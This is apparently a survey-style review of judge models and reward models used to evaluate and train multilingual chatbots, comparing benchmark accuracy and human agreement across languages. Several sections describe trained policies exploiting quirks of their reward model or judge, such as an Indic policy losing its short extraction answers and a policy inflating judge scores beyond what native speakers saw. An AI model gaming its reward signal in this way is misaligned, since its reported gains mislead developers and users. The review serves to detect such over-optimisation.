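The human figures for dialogue come from two earlier studies of other data, so they are only a rough guide. By these figures, a prompted judge agrees with a person about as often as another person does, which the researchers take as support for using such judges. But a judge can match human agreement and still be less reliable. If people disagree because of individual taste, averaging over many raters removes much of the noise, but a judge that overrates a certain style will do so on every pair. The two judges also agreed with each other more often than with people, which the researchers acknowledge is a sign that the judges are alike.

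The dialogue results show why this matters. These are the best-of-n win rates in per cent:

| Policy | Reward model | PaLM 2-L | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 62.9 | 53.7 | 67.6 |
| English | Spanish | 59.1 | 50.7 | 71.4 |
| Spanish | English | 65.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 62.4 | 56.6 | 56.4 |

Both judges gave the English reward model a higher win rate than the Spanish one in both languages, while people favored the Spanish one. The human win rates have standard errors of about 5 points, so the reversal may be due to chance. Still, the human data do not support the judges' ranking.

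### Do policies exploit their own language's reward model?

As a grader, the reward model trained in the policy's own language rarely scored a policy tuned with a foreign reward model above one tuned with its own scores. The prompted judges ranked the foreign-tuned policy higher much more often. For best-of-n summaries, a foreign reward model beat the native one in 17 of 30 cases according to PaLM 2-L and in 16 of 30 according to GPT-4.

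Wu and colleagues suggest that policies exploit quirks in the reward model of their own language. A Turkish reward model might overrate summaries that contain certain Turkish words because those words were common in the summaries that annotators liked. A Turkish policy can learn to use these words. If a German reward model has a similar weakness for some German words, the Turkish policy can't exploit it because it rarely writes those words. If the Turkish reward model also grades the Turkish policy, it will overrate the policy's summaries for the same quirks that the policy learned to exploit in training.

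This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A best-of-n system picks whichever of the 64 answers the native reward model scores highest, so no other way of choosing among them could get a higher score from that model. This would be true even if the reward model were flawless. It's a good reason never to grade a best-of-n system with its own reward model, but only the reinforcement-learning results can provide evidence of quirks.

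The researchers also tested how well word counts alone could predict each reward model's scores. The counts explained 65% of the variance (R²) when a reward model scored summaries in its own language and 63% when it scored summaries in another. This difference is very small and may have another explanation, since a reward model probably processes the words of its own language better, and some words really are signs of a good or bad summary.

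Their third piece of evidence is that reward models trained on translated data did slightly worse, by 1.3 points on average, than those applied directly from another language. A reward model trained on machine-translated Turkish can pick up quirks about Turkish words, which one applied directly from another language cannot. But about three quarters of the gap comes from the English data, which gave an average win rate of 64.7% when used directly and 58.7% after translation. For the other five source languages together, the gap is only about 0.4 points, which translation errors could easily explain.

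There are at least two other explanations for the success of foreign reward models. The English one was trained on 14,031 rated summaries and the others on between 7,700 and 8,700, so it may have been better. Alternatively, PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 may favor the same kinds of summaries as English-speaking annotators. The English reward model predicted human ratings less accurately than the native one in four of the other five languages (62% against 71% in German, for example), yet PaLM 2-L favored the policies tuned with it in all five. This could happen if some of the native models' accuracy came from quirks of the local data, or if the judge favored what English-speaking annotators favor. Human comparisons in German or Turkish could help to separate these explanations, but the study has none.

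Wu and colleagues say they did not observe over-optimisation, because the policies that had moved furthest from their starting models did not have systematically lower or higher win rates. But comparing the end points of different runs could miss over-optimisation, which is a decline within a run. Their policies also hadn't moved very far. The largest KL divergence after reinforcement learning was 4.4, and the Russian policies stayed at 0.15 or below.

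### A judge that cost a policy its short answers

The Gnani.AI judge learned from a large set of preferences in Indian languages, so it should be a better guide to them than a judge trained mostly on English. Raj and colleagues used it to train a policy that was already good at Indic tasks, and tested the policy on tasks with their own scoring rules. These are the scores with the fuller of their two reward set-ups:

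| Test | Before | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting answers from Indic passages (F1) | 50.44 | 17.67 | 19.08 |
| Grounded Indic instruction following | 60.00 | 63.96 | 65.06 |
| Translated Indic instruction following | 63.27 | 59.14 | 58.91 |
| English instruction following | 50.33 | 45.33 | 40.67 |
| Competition maths | 65.42 | 67.08 | 66.04 |

In the extraction test, the model reads a passage and answers a question with a short phrase from it. F1 measures the word overlap between this answer and the reference, and penalises both missing and extra words. If the reference has two words and the model includes both in a twelve-word sentence, recall is 1 because no reference word is missing, but precision is 0.17 because only two of the twelve words match. F1 is then 0.29, even though a reader would call the answer correct.

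Raj and colleagues propose that the policy learned to elaborate because comparisons of helpfulness favour elaborate answers over short quotations. They haven't measured whether the judge has this preference. The idea fits with the rise in grounded instruction following, which calls for prose that such a judge would score well. It also fits results with other judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions with rewards from five judges. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. With GPT-4o-mini, the average answer was 3,869 characters. Adding a length penalty cut this to 1,815 without lowering the test score, so the extra text had not been useful.

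Elaboration can't fully explain the results of the Indic extraction test, however. Before the judge training, 32% of the policy's answers matched the reference exactly. Afterwards, only 1.9% were correct, even under a more lenient rule that accepts the reference phrase anywhere in a longer answer. If the policy had only added words around the right phrase, this score would have stayed high. It may have paraphrased the reference or answered in English. In related runs from a different starting model, only 11% to 53% of the judge-trained policies' answers were mostly in Indic script.

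Such a collapse may not require a judge. The company's released model was never trained with this judge, yet its extraction score fell from 36.51 to 17.19 after training mainly on maths, structured output, tool use and multiple-choice questions. When the team trained that model with the judge, one checkpoint's score rose to 22.79. Perhaps extraction in Indian languages is fragile whenever training doesn't include it, whatever the source of the reward. If so, the judge's contribution is hard to isolate.

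The result also comes from one language and one run of each set-up, without margins of error. But the simpler set-up did no better, and its F1 fell to 19.34 after 20 steps. Both set-ups gave a bonus to the shortest good answer in each group, so if the judge favoured elaboration, the bonus was too small to offset that preference.

The team recovered about 90% of the lost F1 by distillation, bringing the score to 47.13. For 20 steps, they trained the damaged policy to match the word-by-word probabilities of its earlier version, without any reward. They scored the recovered policy only on this test, so it is unclear whether it kept what it had learned from the judge.

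A win rate from the Gnani.AI judge would probably not have revealed the damage, and might have shown it as an improvement. Although the judge read every answer in full during training, the policy still got worse at extracting phrases. A test with a fixed answer key revealed the problem immediately.

### Why clumsy judges can train fluent policies

A judge's weaknesses do not always pass to the policy. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian model with Mistral Nemo as the judge, although Mistral Nemo writes poor Norwegian. The policy had already learned fluent Norwegian from native text. It wrote eight answers to each translated prompt, and Mistral Nemo graded them for general quality, with a good English answer for reference. The grading criteria did not include fluency.

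Five native speakers then compared the fluency of answers to 100 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, they preferred the policy 91.8% of the time over Mistral Nemo and 67.5% of the time over a version of the same base model trained to imitate machine-translated answers.

The researchers repeated the training with seven other judges and measured fluency with a scoring model. The judges' own fluency ranged from 39.0% to 84.2%, but all the policies scored between 92.1% and 94.2%. The policy trained with the least fluent judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, scored 93.1%, and the one trained with the most fluent, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 93.5%. The correlation between judge fluency and policy fluency was 0.067, close to zero.

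The scoring model isn't fully independent of the policies. The team built it from the same base model, so it may favour that model's phrasing. But they trained it on corrected essays by language learners and on text translated into English and back, not on ratings of the policies. When the native speakers had a clear preference, the scoring model's choice matched theirs 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than individual speakers matched the consensus.

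Samuel and colleagues think the policy stayed fluent because it trained only on its own answers. The judge chose among eight answers that were all in good Norwegian, so even a judge that couldn't assess fluency couldn't push the policy towards bad Norwegian. Imitating translated answers does expose a model to bad phrasing, and even a brief phase of it before the judge training lowered the policy's final fluency from 94.2% to 91.0%.

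The same reasoning may explain why the Indic policy changed so much. A judge can shift a policy only in ways that the policy's own answers differ. The Norwegian answers hardly differed in fluency, but answers to an extraction question can easily differ in length and, in a multilingual model, in language. If the judge prefers a certain length or language, training will amplify that preference. Developers choosing a test for over-optimisation could start by sampling several answers to each prompt from the untuned model and noting how they vary.

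The Norwegian result is encouraging for languages without a fluent judge, but it applies only to training. The team used native speakers and a purpose-built scorer to grade the finished policy, and Mistral Nemo's judgments would have been a poor substitute for either.

### How independent does the grader have to be?

The usual precaution is to grade with a different model, but it matters how different that model is. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) used a Qwen model both in the reward and as one of its measures of success on multilingual question answering. As a check, the researchers graded the same answers with a larger Qwen model, which ranked the training methods in the same order and gave the best one an even wider lead. This agreement is weak evidence because models from one family probably share many preferences. The study's other measures, such as overlap with reference answers,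 are a better safeguard.

A judge from another developer is a stronger check. *Autorubric* (2026) used a Gemini model both to supply the reward and to grade the result, and the trained policy scored 0.039 higher than the untrained model. With a GPT model as the judge, the gain was only 0.023. The trained and untrained models wrote new answers for the second test, so some of the difference may be due to chance. A judge also doesn't always give the highest score to the policy it helped to train. Liu and colleagues graded all their policies with GPT-4o-mini, and the policy trained with that judge scored lower than those trained with DeepSeek's and Google's judges.

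The best multilingual evidence comes from Whitehouse and colleagues, who used one of their *MENLO* judges to train a small Qwen policy to write more like a native speaker. They excluded that judge from the grading and used three others. One was a Llama model trained on the same human ratings as the excluded judge, and the other two were general models. For ten of the 47 language varieties, they also asked native speakers. All figures are in per cent, with margins in points:

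| Grader | Varieties | Wins | Losses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 77.9 | 11.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 72.5 | 21.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama judge trained on *MENLO* data | 47 | 63.9 | 9.2 | 54.7 |
| Llama judge trained on *MENLO* data | 10 | 69.7 | 9.6 | 60.0 |
| Native speakers | 10 | 55.7 | 35.2 | 20.5 |

The native speakers agreed that the policy had improved, but their margin was only a third as large as the Llama judge's. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge gave the untrained model an average of 3.36, almost the same as the speakers' 3.31, so it was not too generous in general. But it gave the trained policy 4.22, while the speakers gave it 3.67. The judge's scores were close to the speakers' until the policy had trained against a similar judge, as would be expected if the policy had over-optimised against a weakness that both judges share. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect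 that the judges reward a caricature of native style.

The Llama judge and the Qwen judge that supplied the reward came from different developers but were trained on the same ratings, which could explain their shared weakness. If so, a grader trained on different preference data would be safer, but even that may not be enough. GPT-4.1 was not trained on the *MENLO* ratings and still gave the policy the widest margin of all. Its margin covers all 47 varieties and the speakers' margin covers only ten, so the two can't be compared directly, but the GPT-4.1 result is no evidence that a general model would have graded the policy more strictly.

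Developers can also watch for problems during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If the training judge's scores rise relative to the stronger judge's, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training judge's flaws. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount can't cause a widening gap, but a preference for long answers can, because its effect grows as the answers get longer. If both judges have the same weakness, their scores will rise together and no gap will appear.

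The judge should therefore at least be a different model from the reward model, and preferably one trained on different preference data. Neither precaution is enough to establish how much a policy has improved. That requires a test that doesn't depend on a judge model's preferences. For skills with a right answer, such as extraction, an answer key is enough. For style and fluency, the test has to involve speakers of the language, though not necessarily many. With 100 pairs, the speakers' margin in the *MENLO* test would have had a standard error of about 9 points, small enough to reveal a 40-point error by the judge.

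## How accurate are trained judges outside English?

Developers often choose a judge before any speakers of the language have checked it, so they start from its score on a benchmark. Each benchmark item is a prompt with two answers, one of which has a trusted label as the better answer. The score is how often the judge picks that answer, and random guessing would score about 50%.

### An English test in 23 languages

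Gureja and colleagues released the best-known multilingual version of this test, M-RewardBench, in 2024 and revised it in 2025. They machine-translated RewardBench, an English set of 2,985 pairs, into 23 languages (apparently counting Chinese twice, for its two scripts). They removed pairs that make sense only in English, such as a request for rhymes with "moon", along with some programming questions that were too hard to translate. This left 2,869 pairs per language: 296 of ordinary chat, 407 of harder chat, 736 on safety and 1,430 on reasoning, which here means programming and maths.

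Full scores were published for 23 of the 25 selected judges. Generative judges were about 3 points less accurate on average in other languages than in English. The accuracy of scalar and implicit reward models fell by more than 8 points on average, and by more than 13 for the worst of them.

The losses differed a lot by category. The table shows the average losses for the ten best judges, in points. The first column has the published averages. The other two are calculated from the figures for individual judges, so they don't combine exactly into the first.

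| Category | All ten | Seven generative judges | Three other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 6.22 | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| Hard chat | 5.60 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 5.96 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | 2.26 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Most of the generative judges' advantage is in ordinary chat, which is also the category most like the open-ended questions typically used to measure win rates. Size doesn't explain this advantage, since Gemma 2 9B, a generative judge, lost only 0.6 points in chat, while URM Llama 3.1 8B, a scalar judge of almost the same size, lost 20.8. The generative judges had no advantage in hard chat.

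### How an average hides a weak language

Those two judges have almost the same average accuracy over all the languages, 76.6% for Gemma and 76.2% for URM. But Gemma's accuracy stays between 74.3% and 77.8% in every language, while URM's ranges from 79.8% in Spanish to 64.0% in Hebrew. With 2,869 pairs per language, the standard error is less than a percentage point, so URM really is better than Gemma in Spanish and much worse in Hebrew.

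If URM's errors are random, a developer who used it to compute win rates would measure a true 20-point lead as 12 points in Spanish and less than 6 in Hebrew. The developer might conclude that the tuning had failed in Hebrew, when the judge's errors had caused the difference between the languages.

Gureja and colleagues found that judges tend to do better in languages with more data and in those written in Latin or Cyrillic script. Averaged over the 23 judges with published scores, accuracy is highest in Portuguese, at 70.5%, and lowest in Persian, at 64.1%. (The paper's text names Arabic as the lowest, which doesn't match its full results.) But the amount of data is only a rough guide to accuracy. The researchers' classification ranks Persian and Hindi above Indonesian for data, yet the judges averaged about 64% to 65% in Persian and Hindi and 68.6% in Indonesian.

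Poor translation may cause some of the loss outside English. When the team replaced Google Translate with NLLB, a weaker system, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Human translation might raise the scores further, but the team didn't test this. Since the generative judges lost only about 3 points on average, poor translation could account for a fair part of their loss.

### Is the better answer still better after translation?

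Every score on M-RewardBench depends on the English preference labels still being correct after translation. Gureja and colleagues checked this by asking native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the two answers for a sample of pairs. The speakers initially agreed with the English labels on 84.1% of the pairs in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. After the team filtered the pairs and discussed the disagreements with the speakers, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%.

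Most of the disagreements were about safety. The speakers picked a helpful but harmful answer where the benchmark calls for a refusal, and the researchers treat this as an annotation error. That is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a judge follows the benchmark's rules. But the higher figures then show only that speakers could be brought to agree with the labels, not that they would have chosen them. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in Spanish was 84.7%, higher than the speakers' first-round agreement, but that doesn't make it a better judge of Spanish speakers' preferences than they are.

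The check also covered only three languages, all with a good deal of data. Even after the discussions, 2% to 6% of the labels remained in dispute, so a one-point difference between two judges that both score around 90% is weak evidence of which is better.

### Questions made for other languages

A translated benchmark can't test problems that English doesn't have. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, also object that mistranslations and translationese can sway the judge. Their alternative has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, including Basque, Galician and Swahili, divided into five parts:

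| Part | Pairs | Languages | What makes one answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | 11 | It solves a maths problem correctly |
| Chat | 444 | 7 | People ranked it higher in a real conversation |
| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | It gets a rhyme, a homophone or alphabetical order right |
| Language mixing | 1,203 | 7 | It has no stray words from other languages |
| Safety | 914 | 10 | It refuses a harmful request |

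The 12 judges in the original test had overall scores from 51% to 76%, and some did well on one part but poorly on another. Self-Taught Evaluator, a judge with 70 billion parameters, spotted language mixing 97.6% of the time but got only 60.4% of the linguistics pairs right. GPT-4o got 87.1% on linguistics but only 69.2% on language mixing, so it would be a poor choice for comparing two models if one of them tended to mix English words into its Turkish.

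The judges' accuracy was lower in low-resource languages than in English by 12.8% in linguistics and 18.4% in safety, but it was higher in reasoning. Son and colleagues think the judges did better in reasoning because a Qwen model wrote the solutions, and its wrong solutions were persuasive in English but obviously wrong in low-resource languages, which made the pairs easier to judge. A judge's accuracy in a language therefore also depends on how well the model that wrote the answers can write in that language.

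MM-Eval also contains translated text. In the safety part, Google Translate produced the harmful requests and the unsafe answers, while GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly in each language. The refusals are therefore more fluent as well as safer, and a judge could get these pairs right just by preferring the more fluent answer. Most judges still scored below 50%, so they usually preferred the harmful answer. The chat part, which uses conversations and rankings by people, is the most relevant to win rates, but it has only about 63 pairs per language. At 70% accuracy, the standard error for a single language is almost 6 percentage points.

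A further part uses the same content in 122 languages to test how clearly a judge's scores separate good answers from bad ones. For each language, Son and colleagues take the difference between the average scores of the good and the bad answers, and divide it by the largest such difference in any language. They then average these ratios, so a judge that separated good from bad equally well in every language would score 1. OpenAI's models scored around 0.8 or higher, but the open judges generally did not exceed 0.6. In languages with little data, the open judges' scores for good and bad answers both moved towards the middle of the scale.

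The MM-Eval paper also tested whether a high benchmark score means a judge is useful. Five reward models each picked the best of 32 solutions to multilingual olympiad problems. The models' MM-Eval scores predicted the results well (R² = 0.85), while their scores on M-RewardBench and the English RewardBench did not. This is weak evidence that MM-Eval would also identify the best judge of open-ended answers, because the correlation covers only five models on one maths task and MM-Eval itself contains many maths problems.

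### The scores have risen, but not equally

Judges have improved greatly since these benchmarks appeared. The table combines results, in per cent, from Anugraha and colleagues, whose mR3 judges learned from a larger model in 72 languages, and from Zhang and colleagues. The MM-Eval figures are averages over languages instead of over the five parts, so they aren't comparable with the original figures.

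| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge in 2024 | – | 83.5 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, only prompted | 88.0 | 84.5 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | – | 88.2 | – |
| Nemotron-Multilingual 49B | 89.6 | 89.0 | 76.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, only prompted | 90.3 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| mR3 14B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, only prompted | – | 90.8 | – |

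An open model with four billion parameters and no special training as a judge now outperforms GPT-4 Turbo on M-RewardBench. The accuracy gap between English and the other languages has shrunk to about 1.6 points for the largest mR3 judge.

However, the two multilingual benchmarks can rank judges differently. Nemotron, which Nvidia trained on preferences in 13 languages, beats Qwen3-4B by 4.5 points on M-RewardBench but trails it by almost 4 on MM-Eval. A developer who looked only at M-RewardBench, the translated benchmark, would choose Nemotron, which may be the worse judge.

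Scalar judges still seem to lose more accuracy in some languages. Skywork averages 90.7% in the six European languages for which Zhang and colleagues list separate scores. Its overall average is 88.2%, which implies about 87.3% in the remaining languages, a drop of about 3.4 points. The same calculation for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives 91.3% and 90.6%, a drop of less than a point.

IndoPref, a benchmark of Indonesian preferences, is much harder. The best judge that Anugraha and colleagues tested, the largest mR3 model, scored 74.1%. The benchmark is probably harder because its paired responses are closer in quality, or because choosing between them depends more on taste. The language itself is unlikely to be the reason, since judges do about as well in Indonesian as in most other languages on M-RewardBench.

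### Does a judge need preference data in the language it judges?

Skywork learned only from English preferences, so its 88.2% suggests that English data may be enough if the underlying model is multilingual. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They gathered 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained scalar judges on each version, starting from a Llama and a Qwen model with three billion parameters each, and tested the judges on translations of RewardBench.

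The English-trained judge had the higher average in all eight comparisons. These are its leads in points over the judge trained in the language of the test:

| Category and base model | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories, Llama | 4.3 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| All categories, Qwen | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Reasoning, Llama | 6.9 | 9.4 | 12.9 | 26.7 |
| Reasoning, Qwen | 5.4 | 3.2 | 12.2 | 16.9 |
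| Chat, Llama | 7.2 | 7.6 | 0.2 | −14.0 |
| Chat, Qwen | 2.0 | 6.1 | 2.3 | −11.1 |

The English-trained judges' advantage comes mostly from reasoning, where they lead by an average of 11.7 points. In the other three categories their average lead is only 1.5 points, and in Chinese chat they did far worse. Someone who used the overall average to choose a judge for comparing Chinese chatbots would therefore choose the wrong one.

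Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage of training on English to how training changes the base model. They gave each judge the same text in five languages and measured how similar its internal representations were. Training on English kept the representations closest to the base model's, while training on Korean made those of the five languages most alike, which may erase useful distinctions. But only the English data were original. The rest were machine-translated, and bad translations of programs and mathematical arguments could also explain why the largest gains were in reasoning.

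A more recent study reached the opposite result. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained judges in English, Spanish and Basque to grade single answers from 1 to 5 according to a rubric. They measured the correlation between the judge's grades and the reference grades, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. These are the averages over several base models with eight billion parameters:

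| Training language | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Basque | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Here the judge trained in the language of the test clearly beats the one trained in English, and training on all three languages is better still for Spanish and Basque. (The combined set is three times as large, so some of its advantage may come from repetition.)

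The two studies got opposite results for Spanish, so Basque having less data can't be the whole explanation. The choice of test is a likelier cause. Zubiaga and colleagues used RECON, a benchmark built the same way as the training data, so a judge trained on the Spanish version was tested on almost exactly the task it had been trained for. Hong and colleagues tested their judges on a wider mix of questions. When Zubiaga and colleagues switched to FLASK, which has human grades and a different design, no combination of languages was clearly best.

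The results about size were also different on FLASK. On RECON, tuning made small judges nearly as good as large ones, and a tuned 70-billion-parameter model proficient in Basque beat GPT-5.2 in that language, 0.83 to 0.70. On FLASK, tuning lowered the same model's correlation in Basque from 0.42 to 0.34, while GPT-5.2 reached 0.61. After tuning, the model gave too many top grades. Tuning raised the correlation of an eight-billion-parameter version from 0.21 to 0.31, which was still below the untuned large model's 0.42. Before using a judge on a different kind of data from what it was trained on, evaluators should check that it still beats the untuned model.

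Both studies used machine-translated training data, so neither shows what preference data written in the language would add. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *M-Prometheus*. They trained a Qwen judge with seven billion parameters on English examples, then added examples in French, Portuguese and Chinese that were either translated or written directly in the language by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The translated examples lowered its MM-Eval score from 64.6% to 62.8%. The directly written ones barely changed the score (64.8%), but raised it to 66.2% when the team added Greek and Hindi. On M-RewardBench, translated examples made no difference and directly written ones lowered the score by about a point. M-RewardBench is itself translated, so it may favour judges trained on translated text.

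These effects are small and come from single training runs. The choice of base model mattered far more. Replacing an older Mistral model with Qwen raised accuracy on M-RewardBench by 14 points. The base model also mattered more in Basque, where a model that could already handle the language and was trained on English examples reached 0.76, compared with 0.72 for a general Llama model trained on Basque examples. A developer with a limited budget should therefore start with a base model that is good at the language, even if the only preference data available are in English.

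The instructions can stay in English too. Zubiaga and colleagues got a correlation of 0.73 when they kept the rubric in English in both training and testing, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material. Anugraha and colleagues also found that their judges did best with English instructions and English reasoning, though instructions in the other language worked almost as well.

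Local preferences may still matter despite these results. M-RewardBench and the test that Hong and colleagues used both count a judge as correct when it agrees with labels for English text, so a judge trained on English preferences is bound to score well. Preference data from Korean readers would be useful on pairs where Korean readers want something different, but a translated benchmark may not include those pairs, and any it does include keep their English labels.

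### Pairs that are not in the benchmark

Accuracy on pairs also does not measure how a judge scores single answers. Zhou, Resck and colleagues report in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* that judges that look accurate on pairs can still be systematically harsher or more generous in some languages. If a developer keeps only answers above a fixed score, the share that passes can differ greatly between languages.

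Pombal and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they used judges to improve answers. Each judge graded 30 answers to every question in French, Chinese and Hindi, and the team kept the one with the highest grade. Qwen2.5-14B was right on 80.8% of the pairs in M-RewardBench, but the answers it chose beat the original ones only 54.6% of the time. Hercule, an older judge trained on translated data, was right on 65.1% of the pairs, yet its choices won 64.9% of the time. Hercule was trained to grade single answers, which may be why it was better at choosing them.

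Even when a judge is only used to compare pairs, its benchmark score is valid only for pairs like those in the benchmark, and over-optimisation can make a policy's answers very different from the benchmark's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why online training failed in their Danish test. Their reward model's 88.2% was measured on other models' answers, so they could not have predicted the failure from that score.

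The more common problem is that the pairs are too close in quality. M-RewardBench includes a separate translation test, for which people had rated five translations of each text. GPT-4o picked the better translation 95% of the time when it compared the best and worst English-to-German translations, but only 61% of the time when it compared two of the middle three with similar ratings. A model's answers before and after preference tuning are often about this close. If errors are random, a judge that is right 95% of the time would show a true lead of 20 points as 18, but one that is right 61% of the time would show it as little more than 4.

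## Do judges agree with people who speak the language?

A win rate is meant to predict which answers speakers of the language would choose. The direct way to test a judge is to give it and the speakers the same pairs of answers and compare their verdicts. A benchmark score is less direct because it measures how often the judge matches a fixed set of labels, many of which people assigned to English originals.

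### Wrong about answers, right about models

Instance-level agreement is how often the judge and a person give the same verdict on the same pair of responses. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of models matches people's ranking, when both are based on verdicts added up over many questions.

Suppose Turkish speakers compare three policies with the same baseline on 200 questions each, and two judges read the same 600 pairs. With no ties, the win rates might be:

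| Policy | Speakers | Judge with random errors | Judge that overrates policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 56% | 65% |
| B | 55% | 52% | 55% |
| C | 45% | 48% | 60% |
| Wrong verdicts out of 600 | – | 180 | 30 |

The first judge picks the wrong answer on a random 30% of the pairs. Its errors move every win rate towards 50%, but on average the order of the policies stays the same. The second judge disagrees with the speakers on only 30 pairs, where it chose policy C's answer because that answer was longer. It is right 95% of the time, but it ranks C above both B and the baseline, although speakers prefer the baseline to C.

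A test of preference tuning usually involves only two models, so the main question is whether the judge's errors lean towards one of them. A percentage of agreement can't answer that. It can also be high by chance, for instance when a judge and a person both call most pairs a tie. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

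Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. A variant called Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. For rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.76 means 88% of the pairs are in the same order.

### GPT-4 and the Aya model's human graders

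Much of the early confidence in judge models came from results in English. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* traces the use of these models to a 2023 English-only study in which the best judges matched people's verdicts more than 80% of the time.

Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, made the comparison in more languages. They had trained Aya, a model for 101 languages, and compared it with two variants of an older model, mT0 and mT0x. GPT-4 judged answers in up to ten languages and professional annotators in up to seven. GPT-4 gave Aya average win rates of 87% and 86%, while people gave it 77% against both. The team also compared Aya with Aya Safe, a version trained to refuse harmful requests, which was a much closer contest. These are the approximate averages in per cent, with margins in points:

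| Contest | Grader | Wins | Ties | Losses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya against mT0 and mT0x | GPT-4 | 86.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 76 |
| Aya against mT0 and mT0x | People | 77 | 15 | 8 | 69 |
| Aya against Aya Safe | GPT-4 | 50 | 12 | 38 | 12 |
| Aya against Aya Safe | People | 36 | 36 | 28 | 8 |

Most of the difference in win rates comes from ties. GPT-4 gave Aya a win rate against Aya Safe 14 points higher than people did, but the margins differ by only 4 points. This is a good reason to report margins when comparing a judge with people. The annotators were told to use ties sparingly, but argued that "both bad" was the right verdict when both answers were wrong in different ways.

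GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.3% of the comparisons between Aya and mT0 and 70.4% of those between Aya and mT0x. People chose Aya about 77% of the time, so a judge that always picked Aya would have agreed with them about as often. GPT-4 also chose Aya in some cases where Aya's answers contained severe errors or invented facts, especially in Russian. Aya's answers averaged 310 characters and mT0's averaged 49, and Üstün and colleagues assume that length influenced GPT-4's verdicts to some extent.

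### Full marks for flawed text

GPT-4 also tended to give higher scores than people did. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared its scores with more than 20,000 human judgements in nine languages. Three people rated each text from 0 to 2 on how acceptable it sounded to a native speaker, how good the content was and how well it followed the instructions.

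GPT-4 gave most texts a 2, even when the annotators disagreed with one another or gave lower scores. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the annotators disagreed on 26% of the scores, and GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or a 1 in those cases. Japanese and Czech showed the same pattern. In Japanese, agreement among the annotators was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, while agreement between GPT-4 and the annotators' majority was 0.78. In English, the figures were 0.98 and 0.97.

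Even the high figures are hard to interpret. People also gave most of the texts the top score of 2, so a judge that always gave a 2 would have agreed with them most of the time. GPT-4 powered the application that wrote the texts, so self-preference may have contributed to the high scores it gave.

The team also shuffled 10% of the words in each text and checked whether GPT-4 lowered its score for how natural the text sounded. For documents written from a short prompt, the scores for Chinese and Japanese did not fall. Both languages allow some freedom in word order, which may explain part of this, but a reader would surely notice many of the changes. More detailed instructions only slightly reduced GPT-4's tendency to give high scores, and showing it examples of human scores made no significant difference. Hada and colleagues therefore advise checking a judge against human labels in each language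 before using it.

A judge that is equally generous to both models favours neither. But if it gives 2 out of 2 to both a clumsy answer and a fluent one, a policy gets no credit for learning to write fluently. A policy loses the most credit in languages where its baseline makes the most mistakes.

### Ten Indian languages

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each of ten Indian languages: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. Thirty models answered, though not all in every language. Three people and GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers and scored single answers for language, task quality and invented facts. The people worked on smartphones for Karya, a data company that recruits mainly in rural and marginalised communities.

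| Measure | Comparing pairs | Scoring single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa among people | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Kappa between people and GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| The same, questions about culture | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| The same, other questions | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Kendall's tau between model rankings | 0.76 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 agreed with people much more when it compared two answers than when it scored them separately. It agreed with them less on questions about culture, where people also agreed less with each other (when comparing answers, 0.50 against 0.57 on other questions).

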